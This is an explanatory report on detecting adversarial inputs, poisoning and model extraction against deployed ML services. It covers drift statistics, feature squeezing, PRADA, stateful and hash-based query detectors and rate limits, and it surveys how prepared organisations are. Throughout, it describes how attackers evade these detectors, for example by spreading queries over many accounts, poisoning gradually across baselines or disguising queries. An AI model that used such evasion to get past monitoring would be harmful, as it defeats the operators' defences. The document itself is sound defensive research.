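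Arthur, another early company, was founded in 2018 and opened to the public on December 11, 2019. *AI Monitoring Platform Arthur Launches With $3.3M in Seed Funding* (Glover, 2019) described a product for tracking how well models performed after deployment. In a later press release about a $15 million investment, Arthur named algorithmic bias and data drift as the problems its founders had seen in earlier jobs. The company told AlleyWatch that its revenue had grown 300 percent in six months, partly because the pandemic had changed people's habits so much that models trained on older data no longer worked.

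These companies' own descriptions therefore give no evidence that they sold drift alerts as protection against attackers. Engineers who built monitoring tools also treated drift detection and attack detection as separate tasks. Klaise, Van Looveren and colleagues (2020) discussed performance, outliers, drift and explanations of past predictions as the main areas of monitoring. The documentation of Alibi Detect, an open-source library, lists outlier, adversarial and drift detection separately. Arthur eventually advertised protection against attacks, but Arthur's *The AI Delivery Engine* refers to attacks on language models.

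### How many crafted inputs would trigger an alert?

Drift statistics might reveal attacks, although nobody sold them for that purpose. Suppose a model receives a million ordinary inputs, spread evenly over four bins as in the baseline. An attacker then adds crafted inputs that all fall into the first bin.

| Crafted inputs added | Share of all traffic | Population stability index | Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic |
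|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.00000003 | 0.00007 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.0003 | 0.007 |
| 244,000 | 20% | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 465,000 | 32% | 0.25 | 0.24 |

The attacker would have to supply about a fifth of all traffic to reach even the lower customary threshold. A million legitimate inputs drawn at random from the baseline would produce an index of about 0.000003 on average through chance alone, 100 times the contribution of an attacker who sends 100 inputs. Lowering the threshold would not help, because legitimate traffic would exceed it first.

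A significance test is more sensitive. It would flag 10,000 crafted inputs, because a gap of 0.007 is well above the 0.002 expected by chance. But it would also flag any legitimate change of the same size, such as a popular new mailing list, and it would still miss 100 crafted inputs.

A shorter monitoring period helps only a little. If the million inputs arrive evenly over a day and the attacker sends all 100 within one hour, that hour also contains about 42,000 other inputs. The index for that hour rises by about 0.00002, while chance alone would produce about 0.00007.

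Inputs that fall where the baseline has no data should be easier to notice. The formula would then divide by zero, so a tool has to substitute a tiny baseline share. If it uses one in a million, 100 inputs in the empty bin add about 0.0005 to the index, still far too little to trigger an alert. A simple range rule works better because it can flag even one value that the training data never contained. But evasion rarely requires such values. A spammer adds ordinary words, Skylight's researchers copied strings from a real video game, and every pixel of an adversarial photograph has a brightness also found in ordinary photographs.

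An attack is easier to detect on a little-used model. If the model normally receives 1,000 queries a day and an attacker adds 650 that all fall into one bin, the index reaches 0.38. Someone copying a linear model could avoid this by spreading the queries over several weeks. They could also choose inputs from all the bins, since almost any independent set of inputs provides enough equations.

If the company replaces its baseline whenever it retrains, a drift monitor can miss gradual poisoning, as can a comparison of old and new models. Suppose an attacker moves the four shares from 25 percent each to 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent in ten equal steps, and each step becomes the baseline for the next. No single comparison gives an index above 0.003, although comparing the first and last distributions gives 0.23. Keeping the original baseline would reveal the change, along with any drift that no attacker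 caused. A single use of a backdoor, such as one stop sign with a yellow square, would not noticeably change the statistics.

### Detecting simulated attacks

Rabanser and his co-authors tested drift detectors on pictures from two public collections, one of handwritten digits and one of small colour photographs. They changed 10, 50 or 100 percent of the pictures and gave each detector between 10 and 10,000 pictures to examine. Some changes imitated ordinary faults, such as a rotated camera, random noise or a shortage of one class. Other changes were adversarial, made with the fast gradient sign method.

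The best detector overall used the classifier's predictions rather than the pixels. The classifier returned ten probabilities for each picture, one for each class. The detector ran a separate Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each of the ten, comparing altered pictures with unaltered ones. Because running ten tests raises the chance of a false alarm, the detector used a significance threshold of 0.5 percent for each test instead of 5 percent. A company could add this detector to an existing model without retraining the model.

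The table shows how often this detector detected a change. The second column covers adversarial inputs, averaged over the different shares of altered pictures. The other columns combine all types of change.

| Pictures examined | Adversarial changes | All changes, 10% of pictures altered | All changes, 50% altered | All changes, 100% altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 11% | 14% | 26% |
| 100 | 43% | 25% | 53% | 64% |
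| 1,000 | 83% | 54% | 72% | 84% |
| 10,000 | 90% | 66% | 85% | 86% |

The detector did well on adversarial inputs, which shows that drift detectors can detect some attacks. With 1,000 pictures, it detected the removal of pictures from one class 40 percent of the time, and it detected adversarial changes more often than that. This is probably because the fast gradient sign method pushes the classifier towards wrong answers, which changes the mix of predictions. Another detector, which compared compressed versions of the pictures without using the predictions, detected only 40 percent of the adversarial changes at the same sample size.

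But the attacks in this experiment were very large. They altered at least 10 percent of the inputs, while 100 crafted inputs among a million would be only 0.01 percent. Even at 10 percent, a detector that examined 10,000 pictures missed the change a third of the time. Rabanser and colleagues suggested that looking for individual outliers might work better when so few inputs are unusual.

They also said their method was not meant as a defence against worst-case attacks. Any detector that reduces a picture to a few numbers discards information, so many different pictures produce the same numbers. The researchers thought an accidental change was extremely unlikely to alter the pictures without changing the numbers, but an attacker can look for such a change on purpose. For example, an attacker who knows that the detector monitors predictions can send a mixture of inputs that keeps each predicted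 class at its usual share.

### When attackers cause the drift

Malware authors constantly change their files to avoid detection. A drift alert on a malware classifier may therefore correctly indicate an attack but still be of little use, because new attacks arrive every day. Staff need to know which files the model can no longer judge reliably.

Transcend, which academic researchers published in 2017, compares a new file with the training examples of the class the model has assigned to it, and treats the prediction as doubtful if the file fits them poorly. This can reveal that a classifier is becoming outdated before labels arrive to confirm it. The method is more useful against new malware than against carefully disguised malware, because a file that an attacker has padded with features of harmless programs may fit the harmless class quite well.

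TESSERACT, a 2019 framework for evaluating Android malware classifiers, showed that researchers had often underestimated this ageing. Many had split their data at random, so a classifier could learn from malware that appeared after the files it was tested on, which no deployed product can do. TESSERACT trained classifiers on older files, tested them on newer ones, and found that earlier published results had been too favourable. A company that relied on those results would have expected its model to last longer than it did and might have retrained it too late.

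Google's detection of cryptocurrency mining on its cloud shows what monitoring can achieve under better conditions. According to Bursztein, miners used stolen cards and accounts, some abused the free allowance that Google gives new customers, and thousands of people watched YouTube tutorials on how to abuse it. Mining on rented machines normally loses money, so it had not been an obvious threat.

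Google's monitoring system worked without any examples of mining because it compared each machine's activity with normal use. Its alerts also let Google warn customers whose accounts had been hijacked.

Detection was easier in this case because Google compared the behaviour of individual machines, so one miner did not vanish into an average over the whole cloud, and because the miners could not hide their heavy computing without earning less bitcoin. A spammer, by contrast, loses almost nothing by adding words to a message. The miners were also not attacking a classifier. Bursztein does not report how many honest customers the system flagged, and some of them, such as a film studio starting to render a new scene, may also put sudden heavy demands on their machines.

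Bursztein gives an older example with the same advantages for the defender. In 2005 gambling syndicates found that a $2 ticket for WinFall, a Massachusetts lottery, paid out an average of $2.30 when the jackpot passed $2 million and the lottery divided it among the players. A group from MIT bought enough tickets to trigger this payout three weeks early, before its rivals were ready. The plan required a large purchase, and the lottery noticed because the sales came suddenly and from very few shops.

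### Finding the cause of a change

Staff who receive an alert know that two sets of data differ, but they have to find out why. Fiddler offered explanations that traced a change in a model's predictions to particular features. Nigenda and colleagues describe an operator who receives an alert about the wrong number of columns and finds that another program has started encoding a feature differently. He can undo the program's latest update and see whether the problem disappears. Someone investigating a possible attack has no such simple test, because honest customers and attackers can produce the same change in a feature.

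Rabanser and his co-authors proposed a way to tell whether a change is harmful that needed labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the pictures in the sample. They trained a second classifier to tell baseline pictures from live ones, then picked out the live pictures that it identified with the most confidence. If a person labels those pictures and finds that the original model misjudged many of them, the change is harmful.

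The method also detected an unsuspected difference between the training and test parts of the MNIST digits, which researchers usually treated as random samples from the same source. The second classifier pointed to the digit 6, which leaned slightly to the right in the training part and had a more open shape in the test part. The difference was real but did not harm the model. In another experiment, the detector correctly flagged that the live pictures showed objects from different angles, which again did not harm the model.

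The same procedure could help a reviewer notice a large attack. If the most unusual emails in a batch all advertised one product and the filter had passed every one, the reviewer would soon suspect a spam campaign. The procedure would work less well for images altered too slightly for people to notice. The reviewer would find that the model had misread an ordinary-looking picture, but a faulty camera or an unfamiliar kind of scene can cause the same mistake.

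Staff also need time to investigate alerts. A company that tests 50 features every hour at the 5 percent level can expect about 60 false alerts a day even if nothing has changed. If it divides the 5 percent among the 50 tests, as Rabanser and his co-authors did with their ten, it can expect roughly one a day, but it will miss more real changes. Ordinary drift adds many more alerts for changes that are real but harmless. If staff raise the alert threshold to reduce their workload, attackers can also make larger changes without triggering an alert.

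A drift statistic leaves out information that investigators need to establish that an attack took place. The income bins show how many applications arrived, but not whether they came from thousands of applicants or from one account that changed a single number each time. To find out, investigators have to return to the original requests, if the company kept them.

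## Could adversarial inputs and extraction attempts be detected as they arrived?

A company that hosts a model can examine each request before answering it, and between 2017 and 2019 researchers built detectors to do this. Some checked each input separately for signs of tampering, while others compared a customer's latest query with earlier ones. The detectors worked well against most of the attacks their designers tried, but the tests used public image datasets and, where customers were needed, simulated customers. Real services also have to deal with false alarms, attackers who open many accounts, and attackers who know about the detector.

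### Checking one input at a time

Adversarial changes to a picture often lie in fine detail that isn't needed to recognise it. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, therefore had the model classify each picture twice, once as it arrived and once after "squeezing", which removes some of the detail. A picture without adversarial changes should get nearly the same answer both times. If the answer changes a lot, the detector flags the picture.

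Feature squeezing simplified images by reducing the number of shades, replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbours, or averaging similar patches. For handwritten digits, turning every pixel black or white was enough. If an attacker raises a pixel's brightness from 0.1 to 0.4, it still rounds to 0, as it would have without the attack.

The detector's score is the total difference between the two sets of probabilities:

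score = Σ |gₖ(x) − gₖ(x_squeezed)|

Here gₖ(x) is the probability that the model gives to class k. The score runs from 0, when the answers before and after squeezing are identical, to 2, when the model is certain of one class before squeezing and certain of another after. Suppose the model's probabilities for three classes are 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 for an unaltered picture, and 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10 after squeezing. The score is 0.2. If squeezing an adversarial picture changes the probabilities from 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 to 0.10, 0.85 and 0.05, the score is 1.6. The threshold for large photographs was about 1.2, so the detector would flag only the second picture.

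Because an operator does not know which attack to expect, the detector applied several squeezers and used the highest score. The researchers set the threshold using only unaltered pictures, so that at most 5 percent of them exceeded it. Across eleven kinds of attack, the detector caught 98 percent of successful adversarial digits. It caught about 85 percent of adversarial colour pictures, both small ones and large photographs.

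These averages depend on the mix of attacks. On the small colour pictures, the detector caught nearly all the images made with the slowest and most precise methods but only 21 percent of those made with the fast gradient sign method, the simplest attack. Squeezing had restored the correct answer for at most 38 percent of the pictures altered by that method, so the model often gave the same wrong answer before and after squeezing. The detector also adds computation to every prediction, since with three squeezers the model has to classify each picture four times.

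Xu and colleagues tested attackers who did not know about the detector, and said they could not guarantee that an informed attacker would fail. A 2019 review, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, also limits their results to attackers unaware of the detector. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner found that informed attackers could defeat all ten detectors they examined, which did not include feature squeezing. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) reported that stronger attacks got past feature squeezing as well.

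Squeezing also depends on the harmful change being small and fragile. The strings that Skylight's researchers added to malware to get it past Cylance were neither small nor fragile, and blurring detail does not remove spammers' hidden lists of domain names. A similar detector for files or emails would need a different way to decide which features are unnecessary.

### How many alerts would be real?

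Suppose a service receives a million queries, of which 100 are hostile. A detector catches 90 percent of the hostile queries and has a false positive rate of 1 percent. It raises 90 correct alerts and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 alerts is real. A reviewer who spent a minute on each alert would need about 21 eight-hour days to check them all. Automatically refusing every flagged query would avoid this work but would also block 1 in 100 legitimate queries.

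In general, if r is the share of queries that are hostile, the share of alerts that are real is

r × detection rate / [r × detection rate + (1 − r) × false positive rate]

When r is tiny, the result depends far more on the false positive rate than on the detection rate. The table shows results for different detectors, with hostile queries fixed at 100 in a million.

| Detection rate | False positive rate | Real alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
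|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% (feature squeezing on photographs) | 5% | 85 | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| 90% | 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 100% | 1% | 100 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |

For the service in the example, catching every attack instead of 90 percent hardly changes the share of alerts that are real, while cutting false positives a hundredfold raises it to almost half. Xu and colleagues tested their detector on equal numbers of benign and adversarial pictures, but they wrote that most real inputs are benign, and that a detector with many false positives would be useless for many security tasks even if its accuracy was high. They therefore chose the threshold by its false positive rate, although their rate of 5 percent is still far too high for the service in the example.

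Counting alerts by account helps much more. Suppose the million queries come from 10,000 accounts that send 100 each, and one account sends all the hostile ones. With a 1 percent false positive rate, an honest account gets one false alert on average, while the attacker's account gets about 90 alerts. If false alerts fell at random, hardly any honest account would reach ten, so a rule that required ten alerts would single out the attacker. But in practice they cluster, because a customer with an old camera or an unusual subject may trigger the detector repeatedly. The rule also fails if the attacker sends one query from each of 100 accounts.

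Xu and colleagues saw another benefit in watching a client over time. An attacker trying to get malware past a filter may need only one success, but if the detector also recognises failed attempts, the operator can block the client before an attempt succeeds.

### PRADA and the spacing of queries

Copying a model takes many queries, and each may be a perfectly ordinary input. Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018), in *PRADA*, therefore ignored what a query contained and looked at how far it lay from the client's earlier queries. Their detector works as follows:

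1. A client sends a query, and the model assigns it to a class.
2. PRADA measures the distance from this query to the nearest one it has stored from the same client and the same class. For pictures, it squares the difference at each pixel, adds up the squares and takes the square root.
3. It adds this smallest distance to a list. It stores the query itself only if the distance is large enough, which saves memory.
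4. Once the list has more than 100 distances, PRADA sets aside any that lie more than three standard deviations from the mean and tests whether the rest follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve.
5. If the result falls below a threshold, PRADA raises an alarm. It repeats the test with every new query.

The method relies on the fact that the distance between two random points in a bounded space, such as a cube, approximately follows a normal distribution. Juuti and colleagues expected the distances between an honest client's queries to follow roughly the same pattern, but an attacker's synthetic queries are artificially spaced. In the attack that Papernot and colleagues used against MetaMind, each new picture was made by changing every pixel of an earlier one by 0.1. Each picture of a digit has 784 pixels, so the two pictures are about 0.1 × √784 = 2.8 apart. Hundreds of such pairs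 produce a spike at that distance, which does not fit a normal distribution.

PRADA uses the Shapiro–Wilk test, which gives a number between 0 and 1:

W = (Σ aᵢ x₍ᵢ₎)² / Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²

The x₍ᵢ₎ are the distances sorted from smallest to largest, x̄ is their mean, and the aᵢ are constants based on the typical values in a sorted sample from a normal distribution. W is close to 1 when the distances fit a normal distribution well, and spikes lower it. The researchers tried two other normality tests and chose this one because it separated honest clients from attackers most clearly.

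The PRADA paper tested its detector on a model that read digits and another that classified German traffic signs. It used the attack by Papernot and colleagues, a method by Tramèr and colleagues for small neural networks, and two attacks it introduced, T-RND and COLOR. The table shows how many queries each attacker had made when the alarm went off.

| Model | Threshold for W | Tramèr | Papernot | T-RND | COLOR | False positive rate |
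|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.95 | 5,560 | 120 | 140 | – | 0.0% |
| Digits | 0.96 | 5,560 | 120 | 130 | – | 0.0% |
| Traffic signs | 0.87 | 5,020 | 430 | missed | 550 | 0.0% |
| Traffic signs | 0.90 | 5,020 | 430 | missed | 480 | 0.6% |
| Traffic signs | 0.94 | 5,020 | 430 | 440 | 440 | 0.1%, leaving out one test |

PRADA raised most of its alarms soon after the attacker switched from genuine pictures to synthetic ones. On the digit model, the attacker switched after 100 queries, and PRADA detected the attack 20 to 40 queries later. Banning the attacker at that point would have left them with a poor copy, since the substitute for MetaMind's model was about 25 percent accurate after training on its starting images.

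Tramèr's attack took much longer to detect because it began with 5,000 random pictures, which PRADA did not flag. Juuti and colleagues were not worried, since the attack also makes slow progress when the target is a deep neural network. But simpler models are easier to copy. An attacker can often solve the equations of a linear classifier with random queries alone, and Juuti's team had used random pictures as one of their examples of harmless traffic. PRADA would therefore probably miss such an attack, although they did not test it.

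T-RND went undetected on traffic signs at two of the three thresholds because the spacing of its queries happened to resemble that of ordinary traffic-sign pictures. Raising the threshold to 0.94 caught the attack but triggered many false alarms in one test of honest use, in which the researchers imitated a car that photographs the same sign 30 times as it approaches. The distances in these sequences do not follow a bell curve, because pictures of one sign are close together and pictures of different signs are far apart. The 0.1 percent in the last row excludes these sequences. Juuti and colleagues conceded that PRADA might not be reliable in every setting.

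The researchers simulated 30 honest clients who sent 6,000 queries each and divided each client's queries into 120 groups of 50. The false positive rate is the share of these groups that contained at least one alarm, not the share of queries or clients. At 0.6 percent, a client who sends 6,000 queries would trigger 0.7 false alarms on average, which is a lot if a single alarm leads to a ban. Even at 0.1 percent, about one such client in eight would trigger an alarm if the alarms were spread evenly.

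After an alarm, the service can block the client or give answers that make the client's copy of the model less accurate, such as the model's second or third choice of class. If the service gave these answers to an honest customer flagged by mistake, the customer would not know they were wrong.

PRADA needed between 1 and 30 megabytes of memory for each client, which is manageable for a cloud service. But it offered limited protection against an attacker who knew its method and detection threshold. Juuti and colleagues estimated that such an attacker would need at least 3 to 10 extra queries for every useful one to avoid detection, though they found these extra queries hard to construct. The added expense would not deter many people. In one traffic-sign case, the total came to 47,840 queries, which would have cost $24 at Google's 2016 minimum price of $0.50 per 1,000.

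### Stateful detection of repeated queries

An attacker who crafts an adversarial image by repeated queries sends thousands of slightly altered copies of one picture. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, built a detector that looks for these near-copies and aims to catch the attacker before the adversarial image is finished.

Comparing pixels directly would not work well, since shifting a picture slightly changes many pixel values without changing what it shows. The researchers therefore trained a neural network, the similarity encoder, to turn each picture into a list of 256 numbers. Pictures that look alike should get similar lists. In training, the encoder received a matching pair, such as a picture and a rotated copy, and a pair of unrelated pictures. It learned to minimise

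L = ‖e₁ − e₂‖² + max(0, m² − ‖e₃ − e₄‖²)

where e₁ and e₂ are the lists for the matching pair, e₃ and e₄ those for the unrelated pair, and m a chosen margin. The first term penalises distance between matching pictures. The second penalises unrelated pictures that are closer together than m, and is zero once they are far enough apart.

When a query arrives, the detector finds the 50 most similar earlier queries from the same account and averages their distances from the new one. If the average is below a threshold, the detector flags an attack, and the service bans the account and clears its history. The researchers chose 50 because the threshold they could set rose steeply as they compared more queries, up to about 50, and only slowly after that. A larger number would also have let attackers make more queries before the first possible alarm.

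They set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1 percent of the pictures in the classifier's training set if a customer sent them all in random order. This is one fiftieth of the rate for feature squeezing, but they noted that a real service might need a lower rate. The training set contained 50,000 pictures of animals and vehicles, so that customer would trigger about 50 alarms even though the pictures were varied. Most customers send fewer pictures, so each new picture has fewer others to resemble. But their pictures may also be less varied, especially if they come from one camera.

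Chen and colleagues tested the detector against two attacks. The label-only attack of Ilyas and colleagues estimates gradients. The Boundary Attack starts from an image that already has the label the attacker wants and moves it towards the original while keeping that label. Both attacks succeeded every time, but they set off alarms constantly, as the table shows. The table also includes the best results of attackers who knew about the detector and disguised their queries.

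| Attack | Success rate | Average queries | Average detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient estimation, unmodified | 100% | 325,200 | 6,377 |
| Boundary Attack, unmodified | 100% | 14,720 | 288 |
| Gradient estimation, disguised | 76% | 13,400 | 97 |
| Boundary Attack, disguised | 61% | 34,200 | 240 |
| Substitute model built around one picture, any wrong label | 14% | 8,192 | 82 |

Both unmodified attacks averaged 51 queries per detection. The detector needs 50 earlier queries for comparison, so it repeatedly raised the alarm almost as early as it could.

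The attacks succeeded anyway because a ban does not undo an attacker's progress. He keeps the half-finished picture and the answers he has received, and can continue from a new account. Chen and colleagues therefore measured the defence by how many accounts it forced an attacker to use. They assumed that each account would require something such as a valid credit card or phone number. At the $1.50 per 1,000 queries that Google's image service charged in 2019, the Boundary Attack's queries would cost about $22. If each fraudulent account cost $2 (an invented price), the 288 accounts would add $576.

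A criminal with a valuable target might pay that, but someone who needed a new picture every day probably would not. Much depends on the price of accounts, which the paper does not estimate. Bursztein had described a busy black market in accounts, which tends to make them cheap. Chen and colleagues also tested only a service that returned labels without scores, and had some evidence that a service that returned both would be harder to protect.

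### Rate limits and multiple accounts

A service can also cap how many queries each account sends, which doesn't require judging whether the queries look hostile. Google's image service allowed each user 1,800 queries a minute in 2019, according to Chen and colleagues. The table shows how long several attacks would take under that limit and under a hypothetical limit of 1,000 queries a day.

| Attack | Queries | At 1,800 a minute | At 1,000 a day | At 1,000 a day, with 100 accounts |
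|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a digit classifier on Amazon | 650 | 22 seconds | under a day | under a day |
| Boundary Attack | 14,720 | 8 minutes | 15 days | under a day |
| Gradient estimation, small pictures | 325,200 | 3 hours | 325 days | 3 days |
| Gradient estimation, large photographs, label only | 2.7 million | 25 hours | 7 years | 27 days |

Google's limit would hardly have slowed any of these attacks. The stricter limit would stop a patient attacker with one account from finishing the longest attacks, but it would also drive away a customer who wanted to sort 50,000 photographs. Neither limit would protect a linear model that an attacker can copy with 650 queries.

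A limit is more useful when the detector also stores past queries. Suppose a service keeps each account's queries for 100 hours, and an attacker avoids every ban by waiting until the service deletes them. Chen and colleagues calculated that their most effective disguised attack, which was detected 97 times, would then take more than a year. If the service instead kept each account's last 10,000 queries, the attacker would have to send about 970,000 queries and spend about $1,500 instead of $20. Storage would cost the provider at most 14 cents a month per user.

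An attacker with multiple accounts can weaken all of these measures. PRADA compares each query only with others from the same client, and its designers acknowledged that an attacker with enough clients could defeat it. Against Chen and colleagues' detector, spreading the queries out makes little difference to the number of accounts an attacker needs. If he sent no more than 50 similar queries from each account, the Boundary Attack would take 295 accounts, about as many as he would otherwise lose to bans. But he would never trigger an alarm, so the company would not learn of the attack. Spammers who already control hijacked webmail accounts would have little trouble getting that many.

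The defender has an advantage when the model is sealed inside a device, such as a camera or a car. Juuti and colleagues pointed out that such a model has only one client, and that blocking that client would work. An attacker would then have to buy another device instead of opening another account.

### Attacks that need few or no queries

A detector that compares queries will miss some attacks. Images made on public networks, like those that fooled Clarifai, reach the service only when they are finished, so the detector has no earlier attempts to compare. An attack that sends three queries per image ends long before a detector that compares each query with 50 others can react. Checks on API queries also cannot reveal work on an installed copy of a product, as in the Cylance bypass, or stop scores from leaking through bounced emails, as at Proofpoint.

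Chen and colleagues proposed adding a defence against adversarial images that transfer from other models. They used ensemble adversarial training, which trains a classifier on adversarial images made with several different models. Images made on another network with the fast gradient sign method fooled the ordinary classifier 73.8 percent of the time and the new one 14.4 percent of the time. The new classifier's error rate on unaltered images was about the same, so the attack had lost nearly all its effect. The success rate of images made with a stronger method fell from 59.1 percent to 16.4 percent.

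But the classifier's error rate on unaltered pictures had nearly doubled, from 7.8 to 14.6 percent. A company would have to accept nearly twice as many mistakes for all its customers to resist an attack that might never come. An attacker who does not care which picture the model gets wrong does not need to alter any pictures. If a classifier is 92 percent accurate, he can expect to find a mistake after sending about 13 ordinary pictures.

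### What later detectors changed

Chen and colleagues' detector cleared an account's history after each alarm and then needed 50 more queries before it could raise another. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) reported in *Blacklight* that it therefore flagged less than 2 percent of the queries in an attack. Their own detector turned each picture into a set of short codes, called hashes, that stayed largely the same when someone changed the picture slightly. It looked for matching hashes among recent queries from all accounts, so an attacker could not reset detection by opening a new account.

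In tests, Blacklight detected most attacks after 2 to 6 queries and the Boundary Attack after fewer than 40 on average. It flagged more than 90 percent of the queries in every attack except the Boundary Attack. The service refused to answer each flagged query rather than relying on bans, so attackers didn't get the information they needed to continue. Persistent attackers' success rate fell to zero, compared with 78 to 100 percent under the older detector.

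This advantage did not last. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, report that several later attacks bypassed Blacklight, and they also evaded it themselves. They add that a detector of similar queries may mistake a security camera's long runs of nearly identical pictures for an attack. PRADA had the same difficulty with a car's repeated photographs of one sign.

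Their remedy is a second check on any run of similar queries. An attacker chooses each query in response to the model's last answer, so the probabilities the model returns tend to depend on earlier ones. The researchers expected no such dependence with a camera, which records whatever happens in front of it regardless of the model's answers. They report that, with both checks, the detector found every attack in their experiments with a false positive rate of at most 6 percent, compared with 97 percent and 42 percent for existing detectors.

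A rate of 6 percent is a large improvement, but it would still burden a real service. If one customer in 10,000 is an attacker and the rate applies to each customer once, the detector would produce about 600 false alarms for every real one. Lee and colleagues also say that an attacker can still hide by using multiple accounts, and they test traffic in which only a small share of the queries is hostile.

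Extraction attacks changed too. Yuan, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *ES Attack*, copied neural networks without any data resembling the training set, and none of the three countermeasures they tried prevented it. Other attackers query a model with ordinary photographs from an unrelated collection, which lack the artificial spacing that PRADA looks for. When Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran PRADA on queries of this kind in *D-ADD*, it could barely tell them from normal use, because they scored only slightly lower on its test of normality.

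Mei and colleagues instead compare each account's recent queries with the training data. For each class, their detector stores the mean of the features the network computes from that class's training pictures, and how those features vary together. It then measures how far the account's recent queries depart from these values. This is close to a drift monitor run separately on each account, so a thief's queries are not averaged with those of other customers. When the departure is large, the service returns a random label. The researchers report that the detector substantially outperforms earlier ones.

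Mei and colleagues assume that honest customers' pictures resemble the training data more closely than a thief's do. They recognise that this may not hold when conditions change, and they added a correction for shifts in honest traffic. A single customer whose pictures differ from everyone else's for an innocent reason might still be mistaken for a thief, and would then pay for random labels.

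## How often were commercial models attacked, and were their owners prepared?

Researchers designed detectors such as PRADA against attacks that they or their colleagues had invented. It is hard to establish how often criminals used such attacks on commercial models. Spammers and malware authors routinely evaded classifiers, mostly by simple means, while the known cases of model copying came from researchers and security testers. Few owners were prepared for either evasion or copying. In a study published in February 2020, 22 of the 25 organisations that answered a question about tools said they lacked the right ones to secure their models.

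### Three kinds of evidence

| Evidence | Examples | What it shows about frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Abuse that a company observed | False "not spam" reports at Gmail, the abuse of Tay | Attacks happened at least as often as the company noticed them |
| Demonstrations on live products | Cylance, Proofpoint, Tesla | An attack was possible at the time, whether or not criminals used it |
| Experiments on models that researchers had trained | Copied models on Amazon's service, backdoored traffic-sign classifiers | How well an attack works under stated conditions |

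Only the first kind of evidence counts real attackers, and it gives a minimum rather than a rate. Google reported four large attempts to skew Gmail's spam filter within a few months, but this tells us little about how often small companies were attacked, because few targets are as valuable to a spammer as Gmail. Companies also choose which incidents to publish.

Most research belongs to the third kind. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) identified 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, or defences against them, among those accepted by four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Only 20 percent of the 88 included experiments on a real system, and 63 percent used images. Five percent dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion, where criminals have the clearest motive to fool a classifier.

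The same researchers searched the AI Incident Database, which in August 2022 held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. The keyword "evasion" returned two results, and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. A keyword search misses incidents that journalists described in other words, and the database contains only incidents that somebody noticed and made public.

### Why an attack may leave no record

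A successful evasion looks like a correct decision to the company that runs the model. An email filter, for example, delivers the message and nobody receives an alert. If the attacker prepared the input on their own copy of the product, as Skylight did with Cylance's, the vendor has no queries to examine either.

Even a company that logged everything might not know what to look for. *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) compared models with ordinary software. An operating system records events such as the start of a new program and sends them to a central system, where analysts search for anomalies and can share detection rules in a common format. Models had no agreed list of events to record, and after an attack an investigator would not know whether to start with the model file, the queries, the training data or the hardware.

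Someone who notices a failure may be unable to tell whether it was an attack. In a later survey, two practitioners reported that image-recognition errors had led autonomous vehicles to plan dangerous paths, but they doubted that the errors were intentional. In another survey, practitioners rated from 1 to 100 how easily they would notice an attack. Their answers clustered around 50, and the researchers discarded them as uninformative.

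Companies that recognise an attack still lack an established way to report it. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) found no practical standards for reporting and collecting AI security incidents, although upcoming laws would require such reports. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) still lists model theft and adversarial inputs among the incidents with no clear procedure for detecting them, identifying the attacker or repairing the damage.

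### What 28 organisations told Microsoft

Kumar and his co-authors, all at Microsoft, interviewed people at 28 organisations, 18 of which had more than 1,000 employees. The largest group, ten organisations, worked in cybersecurity, and the others included healthcare providers, government bodies and banks. At each organisation, the researchers spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security. In some organisations, one person held both roles.

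The sample left out start-ups and favoured organisations with fairly mature machine-learning projects and sensitive data, so it probably overstates how well prepared companies were in general. All 28 organisations said the security of their AI systems mattered to their business, but only five had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning. Only six, all large organisations or government bodies, were ready to assign staff to it. One analyst said attacks on models looked "futuristic" and was more worried about targeted phishing and ordinary malware.

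Kumar and colleagues report in their introduction that 25 of 28 organisations lacked tools to secure their models, but in their findings they report 22 of 25. The findings leave out three government organisations that gave no satisfactory answer, and the introduction apparently counts those three as lacking tools. Either way, only three organisations said that they secured their models.

The researchers then showed the interviewees a list of eleven attacks and asked which would affect their organisation most.

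| Attack | Organisations that chose it |
|---|---|
| Data poisoning | 10 |
| Model stealing | 6 |
| Model inversion | 4 |
| Backdoored model | 4 |
| Membership inference | 3 |
| Adversarial inputs | 2 |
| Five others, including physical-world attacks | 0 |

The votes add up to 29, although each organisation could choose only one attack, so at least one number is slightly wrong. Adversarial inputs came close to last, even though most of the research was about them and spammers used them every day. Kumar and his co-authors suggest that Tay's fame explains the fear of poisoning, and a financial technology company mentioned Tay when giving the reason for its choice. Few of the organisations made anything like a car or a drone, which may be why none chose physical attacks.

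Many security analysts also assumed that models built with TensorFlow or similar libraries would resist manipulation because large companies had published the libraries. Ten organisations used hosted services from companies such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and one respondent expected the provider to supply robust algorithms. A provider can protect its own servers but cannot easily tell which of a customer's training records are false.

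### Later surveys

In a 2021 study, Boenisch and colleagues also found little awareness of security among people who build models. Later authors give the sample size as either 83 or 72. Bieringer and colleagues interviewed 15 practitioners for a 2022 study. They found evidence of rudimentary attacks, but most of the developers did not know enough to secure a deployed system.

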